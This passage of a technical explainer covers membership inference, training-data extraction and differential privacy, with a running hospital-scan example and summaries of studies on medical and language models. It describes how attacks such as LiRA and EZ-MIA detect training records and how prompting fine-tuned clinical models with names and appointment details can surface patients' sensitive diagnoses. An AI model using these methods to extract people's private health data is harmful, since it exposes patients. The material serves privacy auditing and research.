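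Attackers can find similar clues in language models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes EZ-MIA, an attack that compares a fine-tuned model (one that developers have trained further on their own texts) with the original pretrained model. The attack uses only the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, training will often have raised the correct token's probability there, even though another token is still more likely. The attack adds up the increases in the correct tokens' probabilities and divides the sum by the total of the decreases.

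A record can also be easy to detect without affecting predictions about anyone else. Most attacks query the model with the record itself, which usually gives the strongest evidence. In the mathematical approximation to neural networks that Ye and colleagues used, querying other inputs added almost no information about a record beyond the model's output on that record. The classifier described earlier, which checks for pixel-for-pixel copies, completely exposes scan 417 but doesn't use it to diagnose the new patient. In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, most of the memorized images had no noticeable influence on any test image.

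### The likelihood-ratio attack

A fixed loss threshold fails because some records are easier than others. A probability of 0.98 for the correct label is unremarkable for an ordinary healthy scan, but for scan 417 it would be strong evidence of membership. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, compares each record with its own baseline:

1. Train many reference models on data similar to the target model's, half of them with the record and half without it. The main experiments used 256 models for most datasets.
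2. Find the probability $p$ that each reference model gives the record's correct label, and convert it to the score $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This conversion makes the scores follow a bell curve more closely.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's score $s$ and divide the height of the first curve at $s$ by the height of the second.

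The result is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. For the ordinary healthy scan, the probabilities of 0.999 and 0.982 correspond to scores of about 7 and 4. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and the target's score is 6.5, the ratio is

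$$\frac{e^{-(6.5-7)^2/2}}{e^{-(6.5-4)^2/2}} = e^{3} \approx 20.$$

The attacker says "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold. If the two curves are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test based on the same score finds more members at the same false-positive rate.

On CIFAR-10, LiRA was only slightly more accurate on average than the loss-threshold attack, but it was far better at identifying members with confidence. An older attack by Long and colleagues, which makes confident guesses only about unusual images, had the lowest accuracy of the three but still found some members.

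| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

#### How far to trust a positive result

The chance that a record is a member depends on both the likelihood ratio and the share of candidate records that are members. With a likelihood ratio of 20, the chance is 95 percent if half of all candidates are members, but about 17 percent if only 1 in 100 is. A single hospital's patients are usually a small share of the people an attacker might ask about, so the lower figure is often more realistic.

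Jebreel and colleagues tested LiRA under conditions less favourable to the attacker. They trained image classifiers with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations to the training images. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of members that LiRA identified at a 0.1 percent false-positive rate from 10.3 to 2.7 percent. Starting from a pretrained network reduced it further, to 0.5 percent, while accuracy on new images rose from 93.6 percent in the original setting to 97.0 percent.

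The attacker also had to choose the threshold using only the reference models, because a real attacker doesn't know which of the target's scores belong to members. With the stronger measures but no pretraining, and with members making up 1 percent of candidates, only 67 percent of positive results were correct on average. The records flagged at the lowest false-positive rates also varied greatly between repeated runs, though rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable. Whether a particular person appears on a short list of exposed records can therefore depend partly on training randomness.

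### Why rare records are the most exposed

A model that hasn't trained on scan 417 gives its label a low probability, and one that has gives it a high probability, so the two bell curves lie far apart. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derive how this separation arises in linear regression. For a record in a dataset of $n$ records with $p$ features, the expected difference between the loss without the record in training and the loss with it is approximately

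$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon^2\,\bar h}{n-p}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the record's population leverage, which measures how unusual its features are, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between its outcome and the value the true pattern gives. With a single feature, a patient three standard deviations from the average has a leverage of 9, compared with 1 for a patient one standard deviation away. If the first patient's outcome is also twice as far from the true pattern, that patient's expected difference in loss is $9 \times 2^2 = 36$ times the second patient's.

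A patient with unusual features is therefore not very exposed if the general pattern already predicts their outcome. This is consistent with Feldman's premise that a model has to memorize a rare label only when it can't infer the label from other data. The formula also implies that each record's exposure shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the dataset grows.

For neural networks, Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same idea to the last layer, which is linear in most designs. Their score requires only one trained model and was consistently better than the training loss or the size of a record's gradient at identifying the records most exposed to LiRA. A hospital could use it to choose which records to test with reference models. But the score treats the earlier layers as fixed, and much of the memorization in networks happens there, so a low score is weak evidence that a record is safe.

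#### Removing the most exposed records

Deleting exposed records as a precaution exposes others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used 200,000 networks to measure the exposure of every CIFAR-10 training image. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new networks on the remaining 45,000.

Before the removal, at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, LiRA found 1.5 percent of all members, but only 0.1 percent of members among the 45,000 images that would remain. After the removal, the rate for those remaining images rose to 0.6 percent. It would have stayed at 0.1 percent if exposure were a fixed property of each image, but removing the outliers exposed other images that had been harder to detect.

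Suppose the clinic has two scans that show different forms of the same rare disease. While both are in the training data, each helps the network predict the other's label. If the first patient withdraws their scan, the second patient's scan becomes the only example of the disease. The network has to memorize that scan's label, which makes the second patient's presence in the training data easier to detect.

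Carlini and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Two independent sets of 100,000 networks shared 4,974 of their 5,000 most exposed images, so measurement noise was negligible. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The researchers also replaced the removed images with 5,000 randomly labelled outliers from CIFAR-100. The remaining CIFAR-10 images stayed exposed, so the cause was not that the removal had freed up capacity to memorize them.

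Most of the effect on an image comes from removing a small number of relevant images. For ten of the images whose exposure rose most, removing all 5,000 outliers increased the attacker's average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only the 25 most relevant images for each target produced more than half of that increase. A developer who honours one patient's deletion request can therefore make another patient easier to identify, and someone who can get chosen records deleted could use this to expose a particular person. It also means that a privacy test applies only to the exact dataset on which the model trained.

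### Attacks on language models

LiRA is hard to apply to large language models because it requires training many models of similar size. Hayes and colleagues ran the largest such test, training more than 4,000 models on web text, each with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

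When the models saw each text once and the amount of text grew with the size of the model, as is common practice, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 barely raised the AUC, so a shortage of reference models doesn't explain the modest scores.

Repetition made the texts much easier to detect. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 when the model instead trained twice on half of it. Texts from late in training were also easier to detect than earlier ones. But for many members, the chance of a correct result was close to 50 percent, and the result could change with the random seed or the choice of target model.

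Fine-tuned models are far more exposed to membership inference, because developers often train them on a small dataset several times. Ilić and colleagues used the EZ-MIA attack on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on encyclopedia text and identified 66.3 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 17.5 percent for the best earlier attack. EZ-MIA needs no reference model other than the original pretrained one, but the attacker must be able to see each token's probability.

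The method of fine-tuning also matters a great deal. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

| Model, fine-tuned on news articles | Members found, all weights trained | Members found, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

These figures are also for a 1 percent false-positive rate. They suggest that a hospital could expose most of its discharge letters by fine-tuning a model on them, even if outsiders can detect very little of the model's original training data.

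### Tests that detect the date of a document

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 for attacks on large pretrained models, well above the modest results described earlier. Hayes and colleagues explain that these studies used documents from before the model's training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members. The two groups differ in topics, names and style, so an attack can separate them without detecting any effect of training. Even a program without access to the model could do well by looking for recent dates. When researchers draw both groups from the same source, many of these attacks do barely better than guessing.

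Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat this as a causal problem, like judging a drug by comparing patients who took it with those who didn't. The treatment is including a record in the training data, and the outcome is the record's membership score. They define memorization as the causal effect of inclusion on that score and distinguish three ways to measure it.

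- Researchers can train a new model for each record and toss a coin to decide whether to include it. This is equivalent to a randomized trial, but it takes a very large amount of computation.
- They can train one model with a random selection of records, which may be real ones or artificial canaries. Each record's score then also depends on which other records they included, much as one person's vaccination affects a neighbour's risk of infection.
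- They can test a finished model without retraining. The scores still affect one another, and members and non-members may also differ in ways unrelated to training.

Even and colleagues provide methods to correct for these problems, including the differences between members and non-members. Correcting for those differences works only if every kind of document had some chance of being included in the training data and some chance of being left out. If the training data contained every news article from before the cutoff and none from after it, no article about a later event could serve as a fair comparison.

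Their framework also limits what we can learn about a single record from one model. The model either trained on scan 417 or didn't, so we observe only one of the two scores. A study of many records can estimate the average effect of inclusion, but this average could be small even if scan 417 has a very large effect. To measure that effect, we still have to train models repeatedly with and without the scan.

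### Near-duplicates and claims about an exact record

Even a well-calibrated membership test can identify the wrong record. Suppose a model trained on a parish newsletter that reprinted most of a newspaper article about the village clinic, but never trained on the article itself. The model will assign the article an unusually high probability, and the test may classify it as training data.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested how often this happens. They fine-tuned language models with 2.8 billion weights on news articles, many of which had near-duplicates because several outlets published versions of the same story. They calibrated LiRA in the usual way, using models trained on neither the article being tested nor its near-duplicates, and set the false-positive rate to 1 percent. When a model had trained on the near-duplicates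 but not on the article, LiRA wrongly classified the article as a member 99.7 percent of the time. The false-positive rate did not increase this way for articles without near-duplicates.

Removing near-duplicates before training did not prevent false positives. Liu and colleagues deleted texts that shared at least 80 percent of their five-token sequences and then trained new models. In tests with the false-positive rate set to 5 percent, the less similar versions that remained still caused false positives for at least 92 percent of articles. Paraphrases with almost no wording in common caused them for about 10 percent.

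To separate the effect of the exact record from that of its near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues compared models trained with both, with only the exact record, with only the near-duplicates, and with neither. The table gives the AUC for three comparisons.

| Task | Detecting the record, no near-duplicates in training | Detecting near-duplicates, record absent | Detecting the record, near-duplicates in training |
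|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Predicting text, syndicated news | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Classifying short news texts | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Predicting text, short news texts | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In classification, the model already learns the label from near-duplicates, so adding the exact record changes almost nothing, as with the clinic's duplicate scans. In text prediction, each further exposure to the exact words makes them more predictable, so adding the exact record has its own effect. The last two rows both use GPT-2 and the same target texts, which shows that the task causes this difference.

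The extra trace is still hard to use without knowing which near-duplicates were in the training data. For the syndicated news, even a test built with knowledge of how the scores behave in all four situations reached an AUC of only 0.74. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers who can't rule out near-duplicates report only that the model trained on similar content. Testers would need other evidence, such as access to the training data, to prove that the model trained on one exact record.

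### What a test result implies for one diagnosis

Suppose a membership test flags scan 417 as a training example for the network that has just diagnosed the new patient. The result makes it more likely that the network trained on scan 417 or a close copy, by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio and on how common members are among the candidates. It doesn't show that the new patient's diagnosis depends on the scan, because the test measured only the network's output for scan 417.

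The clinic can use the reference models to help answer that second question. If it trained 256 of them for LiRA, half with scan 417 and half without, it can run the new patient's scan through all of them and compare how often each half diagnoses the rare disease. This takes little extra computation and estimates scan 417's influence on the diagnosis much as Feldman and Zhang did. The estimate describes the average reference model, so it is only as good as the clinic's imitation of the original training procedure and data.

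A negative result is usually much weaker evidence than a positive one. At a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, LiRA missed more than 91 percent of the members in CIFAR-10. If a record had a 50 percent chance of being a member before such a test, a negative result would lower that chance only to about 48 percent. Failing to detect a record also doesn't put a limit on its influence, because the limit derived earlier applies only if every possible test would fail, including tests that query the model about other patients.

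Even a perfect test of one file can miss a person's influence. If the clinic stored scan 417 twice, no test of a one-neighbour classifier can tell whether one of the copies is missing. A test of whether predictions depend on a person's data therefore has to include or leave out all of that person's files together.

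## Disclosure of a single patient's record

Membership inference normally starts from a record the attacker already has. A patient may have more to fear from someone who knows only a little about them and uses a model to learn the rest. Health-record models make this possible in principle. Developers convert each patient's hospital history into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, test results and the time between them, then train a network to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word. Given the start of a history, the model can generate a continuation.

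Suppose a patient's medical history begins with diabetes, high blood pressure and a foot ulcer, and the model continues it with kidney disease, which the patient did develop. The model may have memorized this patient's record, or it may have learned from thousands of other records that such patients often develop kidney disease. Either would produce the same continuation, so we can't tell from the continuation alone which happened.

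Researchers can separate the average effect of training on patients' own records from that of general patterns by testing the model on similar patients whose records they kept out of the training data. If a model predicts the next diagnosis correctly for 600 of 1,000 training patients and 590 of 1,000 held-out patients, general patterns explain nearly all of its success. Training on the patients' own records accounts for only about ten of the 600 correct answers, and researchers can't tell from the answers which ten.

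Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce part of its training data. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) applies a definition from language-model research to electronic health records (EHRs). A continuation $s$ is extractable if it follows some opening $p$ in the training data and the model, given $p$ and always choosing the most likely next token, outputs $s$.

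Like the earlier definitions of text memorization, this one doesn't use a leave-one-out comparison, so a run of normal blood tests can count as extracted even if a model trained without the record would have predicted it. The definition can also miss a leak. If training on a patient's record raises the probability of an HIV diagnosis from 1 to 45 percent, but another code has a probability of 50 percent, the model will output the other code and the diagnosis won't count as extracted.

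### Canaries and exposure

A canary avoids the problem of predictable records because it is random. If an auditor adds a made-up patient with the code 2893 to the training data, medical knowledge won't help a model predict that code. A model that gives 2893 an unusually high probability when prompted with the rest of the record must have learned it from the canary.

Exposure measures how strongly a model favours the right code. The auditor ranks all the possible codes by the probability the model gives them. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible codes and the right one has rank $r$, then

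$$\mathrm{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| - \log_2 r.$$

With 10,000 four-digit codes, the maximum exposure is 13.29, for a code ranked first. A code ranked 100th has an exposure of 6.64, and a model that wasn't trained on it would rank it that high only 1 percent of the time. A model can be unlikely to output a code even when its exposure is high, because a code with a probability of only 0.1 percent still ranks first if every other code is less likely.

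Results also depend on how the auditor designs the canaries. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to rewrite emails that contained four-digit codes. When the code was visible in the original email during training, the models could copy it, and they failed to recall it when the researchers later removed it from the prompt, even after many repetitions in training. When the code was hidden during training, the models had to predict it from the rest of the email and could later recall it reliably.

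Canary codes that appeared twice in training had clearly raised exposure when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared twice. Canaries placed late in training were also easier to detect. A low result from one test design is therefore weak evidence that real records are safe.

### An audit of models trained on 228,508 patients

In November 2026, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues published *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained models with 49.5 million weights on the records of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. They tested the models early in training, when loss on held-out patients was lowest, and at the end.

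The first test measured reconstruction. The researchers gave the model up to 400 tokens of each history from 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, and had it predict the next 100. Accuracy rose with longer prompts in both groups. At the two later stages, when the prompt had 320 to 400 tokens, accuracy was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients, which is less than one extra correct token in 100 on average.

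The second test measured whether the model would reveal a sensitive diagnosis, depression. For 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with depression, the prompt was the shortest opening of the record that distinguished the patient from everyone in the training data, and it never included the depression code. The model wrote 20 continuations per patient, and the researchers counted how many contained the code. The code appeared about as often for held-out patients as for training patients, and the differences were all within the margin of error. For patients without depression, the model wrongly produced the code in 11 to 12 percent of continuations.

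For the third test, the researchers added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model on the labelled records. They measured label recovery by the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for membership inference. Here it is the probability that the model favours A more strongly for a random patient labelled A than for a random patient labelled B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recovery gives 1.

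| Stage of training | Label AUROC, training patients | Label AUROC, held-out patients | Depression produced, training patients | Depression produced, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.512 | 0.503 | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| Lowest held-out loss | 0.549 | 0.500 | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| End | 0.548 | 0.498 | 16.0% | 17.4% |

The rise from 0.512 to 0.549 is clear evidence of memorization, because nothing else could link a patient to a random label, but the effect is weak. At the point of lowest loss, the model gave a probability above 55 percent to the right label for 30,529 training patients and to the wrong label for 22,311. Anyone who trusted these guesses would be right about 58 percent of the time.

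To check that the tests could detect strong memorization, the researchers also trained a model on only 1,000 patients until it badly overfitted. Its label AUROC was 1.000 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out ones, and it reconstructed its training patients' histories almost perfectly when given enough context. This rules out the possibility that the full model's results were weak because the tests can't detect any memorization, but it doesn't show how well they detect memorization of a few patients among 228,508.

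### Changing a detail to test for recall

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) proposed a set of six tests that also covers how much harm a disclosure would do. They want a model to suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. But they don't want it to suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data. They applied the tests to EHRMamba2, another model trained on MIMIC-IV.

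| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the model reproduce a patient's later codes? | Closer matches with longer prompts, but the best were mostly routine laboratory results |
| Does it produce a sensitive diagnosis missing from the prompt? | Near chance from demographics alone, AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 from 50 codes |
| Can a classifier find sensitive diagnoses in the model's internal representation of a patient? | Near chance |
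| Can an attacker detect membership? | No significant difference |
| Does a sensitive prediction change when the patient's age changes? | Similar predictions at similar ages in the examples shown |
| Are small groups more exposed? | Two cases flagged among patients with a code that occurs once |

An AUROC of 0.75 may reflect only good medical inference. In one case, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and Tonekaboni and colleagues considered this prediction reasonable. In another, the prompt described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and 31 percent of the continuations included alcohol abuse. The researchers flagged this case for further testing, although a doctor might also suspect alcohol abuse.

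The age test is their main way of separating recall from inference. They change the patient's age, keep the other codes the same, and treat a sharp change in the prediction as a sign that the model memorized the individual. However, age can also affect a diagnosis for ordinary medical reasons. In their appendix, they also interpret the test the opposite way, treating a prediction that persists after the change as the sign of memorization.

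They checked the test on an artificial model that always produced the digit 9 after sequences starting with 0 and 1. Changing the first digit reduced the frequency of 9 from 100 percent to about 2.5 percent. But this model followed a general rule for every such sequence, so the same drop could occur without any memory of an individual. The test can identify suspicious predictions, but showing that a patient's record caused them requires a comparison with models trained without that record.

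### Models trained on doctors' notes

Language models trained on clinical notes have disclosed far more. Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System (*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026). They then gave the models the start of each record and looked for runs of at least 30 tokens in the output that matched the rest of the record.

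The match rates rose from 2.3 and 4.6 percent with 50 tokens of the record as a prompt to 28.2 and 30.5 percent with 500 tokens. Versions of the models that had never trained on these records reached 7.2 and 8.8 percent with the longer prompts, so some of the matches don't require memorization of the record. In 10,000 outputs from one fine-tuned model, the researchers found 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifying details that US law covers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. A manual review of 200 outputs that overlapped with the original notes found 30 pieces that the detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use.

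Stopping training before the model overfits would not have prevented this. Memorization rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Later training didn't reliably erase memorized text either. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues compared a medical model before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. With 500-token prompts from clinical guidelines, 87 percent of the passages reproduced by at least one version were reproduced by both.

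Some of this memorization is harmless. Li and colleagues distinguish between useful recall of medical knowledge, repeated boilerplate, and disclosure of patients' details. Of 400 memorized passages they sampled from the guidelines, 192 were the same website disclaimer.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested how much an attacker would need to know to extract a patient's sensitive diagnoses from a model. They trained a model with 9 billion weights on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of family doctors, with the patients' names left in. They then prompted it to write notes about patients in the training data and about other patients matched on age, sex and number of notes. They used another language model to check whether each generated note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. The table gives the average AUROC for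 telling patients with a diagnosis from those without it.

| What the attacker knows | Training patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, such as age and occupation | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Demographics and name | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Demographics, name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.52 |

An appointment reminder could contain all the details in the last row. With those details, the gap between training patients and other patients was 0.32 for HIV and 0.29 for abortion. These figures cover only generated notes that mention the diagnosis, so they don't mean that the model would reveal most patients' HIV status. The experiment is also a severe case, because the researchers left the names in the notes and trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis.

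When the model was given the appointment details, 96 percent of the notes it generated copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's training notes. But 36 percent of the copied tokens were standard text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, so counting all copied text would overstate the harm.

Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so the model can learn the same detail from several notes. Of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5 percent appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Deleting one note may therefore have no effect, as with the clinic's duplicate scans.

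The much weaker results in the November audit could be due to its model, which had less than a hundredth as many weights, or to its training data, which contained codes without names. No experiment has tested the effects of these differences separately, so neither result gives a general rate of disclosure for medical models.

### What the averages hide about rare patients

The average gap can be small even if a model discloses a few patients' records completely. Suppose the model in the November audit predicts 20 of 100 tokens correctly for a typical held-out patient. If it predicted all 100 for 24 of the 3,000 training patients and 20 for each of the others, the average gap would be about 0.64 percentage points, which is in the range that Stibbe and colleagues found. If the model had produced the depression code in every continuation for four of the 300 training patients, the average would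 have risen by about 1 point, too little for the test to detect.

The random labels give better evidence about individuals, because Stibbe and colleagues counted how many patients had extreme scores. At the point of lowest loss, the model gave the right label a probability above 75 percent for only one of the 228,508 training patients, and it gave the wrong label a probability that high for one other. So it didn't strongly memorize the labels of any substantial group of patients. But a label that appears once at the end of a record is a poor stand-in for a rare disease, which may affect a patient's drugs, tests and hospital visits for years.

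Tonekaboni and colleagues tested rare patients separately. They prompted EHRMamba2 with a patient's age and a diagnosis or procedure code that occurred only once in the training data. The two cases they flagged involved codes for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, which already nearly reveal the sensitive diagnosis. They also tested patients aged 85 and over, about 5 percent of the data, and the model never produced a sensitive diagnosis often enough to be flagged. Neither test compared models trained with and without these patients.

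An attack's average success rate can hide the risk to individual patients. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference on diagnostic models. For some patients it succeeded almost every time, even when its average success was close to chance. Underrepresented groups were more exposed, and Nature Asia's summary of the study lists people with rare diseases among them. It is still an open question whether the same people are more exposed to other attacks, such as extraction.

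A distinctive appearance, as well as rarity, can cause a model to memorize an image. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues compared medical image models trained with and without particular images and found that the rarest class was not the most memorized. In a dataset with equally common classes, changing the images of one class to greyscale raised its memorization score from 0.004 to 0.480. An audit that selects patients only by how rare their diagnosis is could therefore miss someone with a common disease and an unusual scan.

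The disclosure tests can also miss a leak because they include so few questions. The November audit covered one common diagnosis, depression, used very short prompts and stopped each continuation after 1,000 tokens. About a third of the patients with depression first received that code more than 1,000 tokens into their record. The result might be different with a longer prompt, a rarer diagnosis or an attacker who knows the patient's medications.

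None of these studies measures how much training on one rare patient's record changes what a model discloses about that patient. Researchers could measure this with Feldman and Zhang's method by training, say, 64 models, each on a random half of the patients. They would then give the models the same prompt and compare how often those trained with and without a patient's files produced that patient's diagnosis. This would give a separate estimate for every patient, including those with a code no one else has, but 64 models could detect only large effects.

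## Differential privacy and its cost for rare cases

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. A hospital that trains its model this way can promise the patient behind scan 417 that the model will be much the same with or without that scan. The same limit prevents the model from learning the rare disease from that scan alone.

A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every dataset $S$, every record $i$ and every set $O$ of possible outcomes,

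$$\Pr[A(S) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(S^{\setminus i}) \in O] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. An outcome can be any property of the finished model, such as the answer it gives for one patient. The first parameter, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), sets the largest factor by which one record can change a probability. Smaller values mean stronger privacy. The second, $\delta$, allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. A procedure that published one complete record, picked at random from 10,000, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$.

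### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary gradient training:

1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example in it.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that is longer than a fixed length $C$ to exactly $C$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to the total, and move the weights.
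4. Keep account of the privacy loss over all the steps, which gives the final $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

For learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\Bigl[\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i \,\min\Bigl(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Bigr) + \text{noise}\Bigr].$$

Clipping ensures that one example can shift the total by at most $C$, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The model can still learn patterns that many examples share. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained this way from the start. Training took 100,000 steps, each using a batch of about 518,000 text sequences and noise with a standard deviation of about $0.61C$.

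Suppose one sequence appears in four of those batches. It can push the weights in any one direction by at most $4C$ in total, while the noise in that direction builds up to a standard deviation of about $0.61C \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 190C$. A pattern shared by 1 percent of sequences can contribute about $5{,}200C$ in a single step. (This is a simplification, because in real training each step also affects the later ones.)

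### How far one record can raise the chance of a correct answer

Let $p$ be the probability that a model trained without scan 417 correctly diagnoses the new patient, and $q$ the probability for a model trained with it. If we ignore $\delta$, the definition gives $q \le e^{\varepsilon} p$. Applied to wrong answers with the datasets swapped, it also gives $1-p \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-q)$. Therefore

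$$q \;\le\; \min\bigl(e^{\varepsilon} p,\;\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-p)\bigr).$$

The largest possible gap between $q$ and $p$, over all values of $p$, is $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. This limits any record's influence on any prediction, so it also limits the memorization score and leave-one-out unfairness.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest chance, starting from 10% | Highest chance, starting from 1% | Largest possible influence |
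|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 74% | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 96% | 20% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.999 |

If a model trained without the scan would predict the disease 10 percent of the time, $\varepsilon = 1$ limits a model trained with it to about 27 percent. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the permitted increase is a factor of 2,981, which is too large to be a useful limit.

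The bound applies to every outcome of training, including a correct diagnosis for the new patient. In the earlier neural-network example, training on scan 417 raised the chance of that diagnosis from 5 to 80 percent, so a correct diagnosis was strong evidence that the scan was in the training data. A bound that rules out such strong evidence also rules out the improvement in diagnosis. This 16-fold increase requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 2.8. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the chance could rise only from 5 to about 14 percent.

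The same limit reduces the harm from a clerk's wrong label on scan 417, because the procedure treats right and wrong labels alike. Li and colleagues criticize privacy methods that suppress noisy examples for also discarding valid rare ones.

Feldman applies the bound to singletons whose labels a model can't infer from other data. With ten equally likely classes, a model trained at $\varepsilon = 1$ labels at most 27 percent of them correctly on average. In the earlier Zipf example, where singletons made up 17 percent of the data, this adds at least

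$$0.17 \times 0.73 \times 0.47 \approx 0.06$$

to the error rate, most of the 0.07 lost by a model that can't memorize at all. Other methods that limit memorization, such as strong regularization or compressing a model, incur the same kind of cost without providing a privacy guarantee.

The limit loosens quickly when several records support the same answer. For $k$ records the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so two scans of the disease at $\varepsilon = 1$ could raise the chance from 10 percent to at most 74 percent. A model trained with DP-SGD may learn much less than this limit allows.

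### Early evidence of unequal losses

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. The network trained without differential privacy recognized 97 percent of 8s and 99 percent of 2s. The network trained with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 6.23$ recognized 77 percent of 8s and 98 percent of 2s.

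Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on the 8s at 93 percent, so the combination caused the damage. A batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, and the network needed large gradients from them to learn the digit. Clipping cut those gradients to length 1, about the size of the noise. When only 50 images of an 8 remained, the network could not learn the digit at all with $\varepsilon$ below 10.

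They found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and less common groups of animals. Group size was not the only factor, since the private model still did well on reptiles, a fairly small class. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an even larger gap, with accuracy falling by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and 68 on an underrepresented one. It also warns that the smaller group does not always lose more accuracy.

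In health care, the first results were poor for almost all patients. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 21,877 hospital stays. Private training lowered the AUROC of a linear model from 0.82 to 0.60 at $\varepsilon = 3.5$, and that of a neural network from 0.79 to 0.53 at $\varepsilon = 2.7$. For a network that identified 14 conditions on chest X-rays, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

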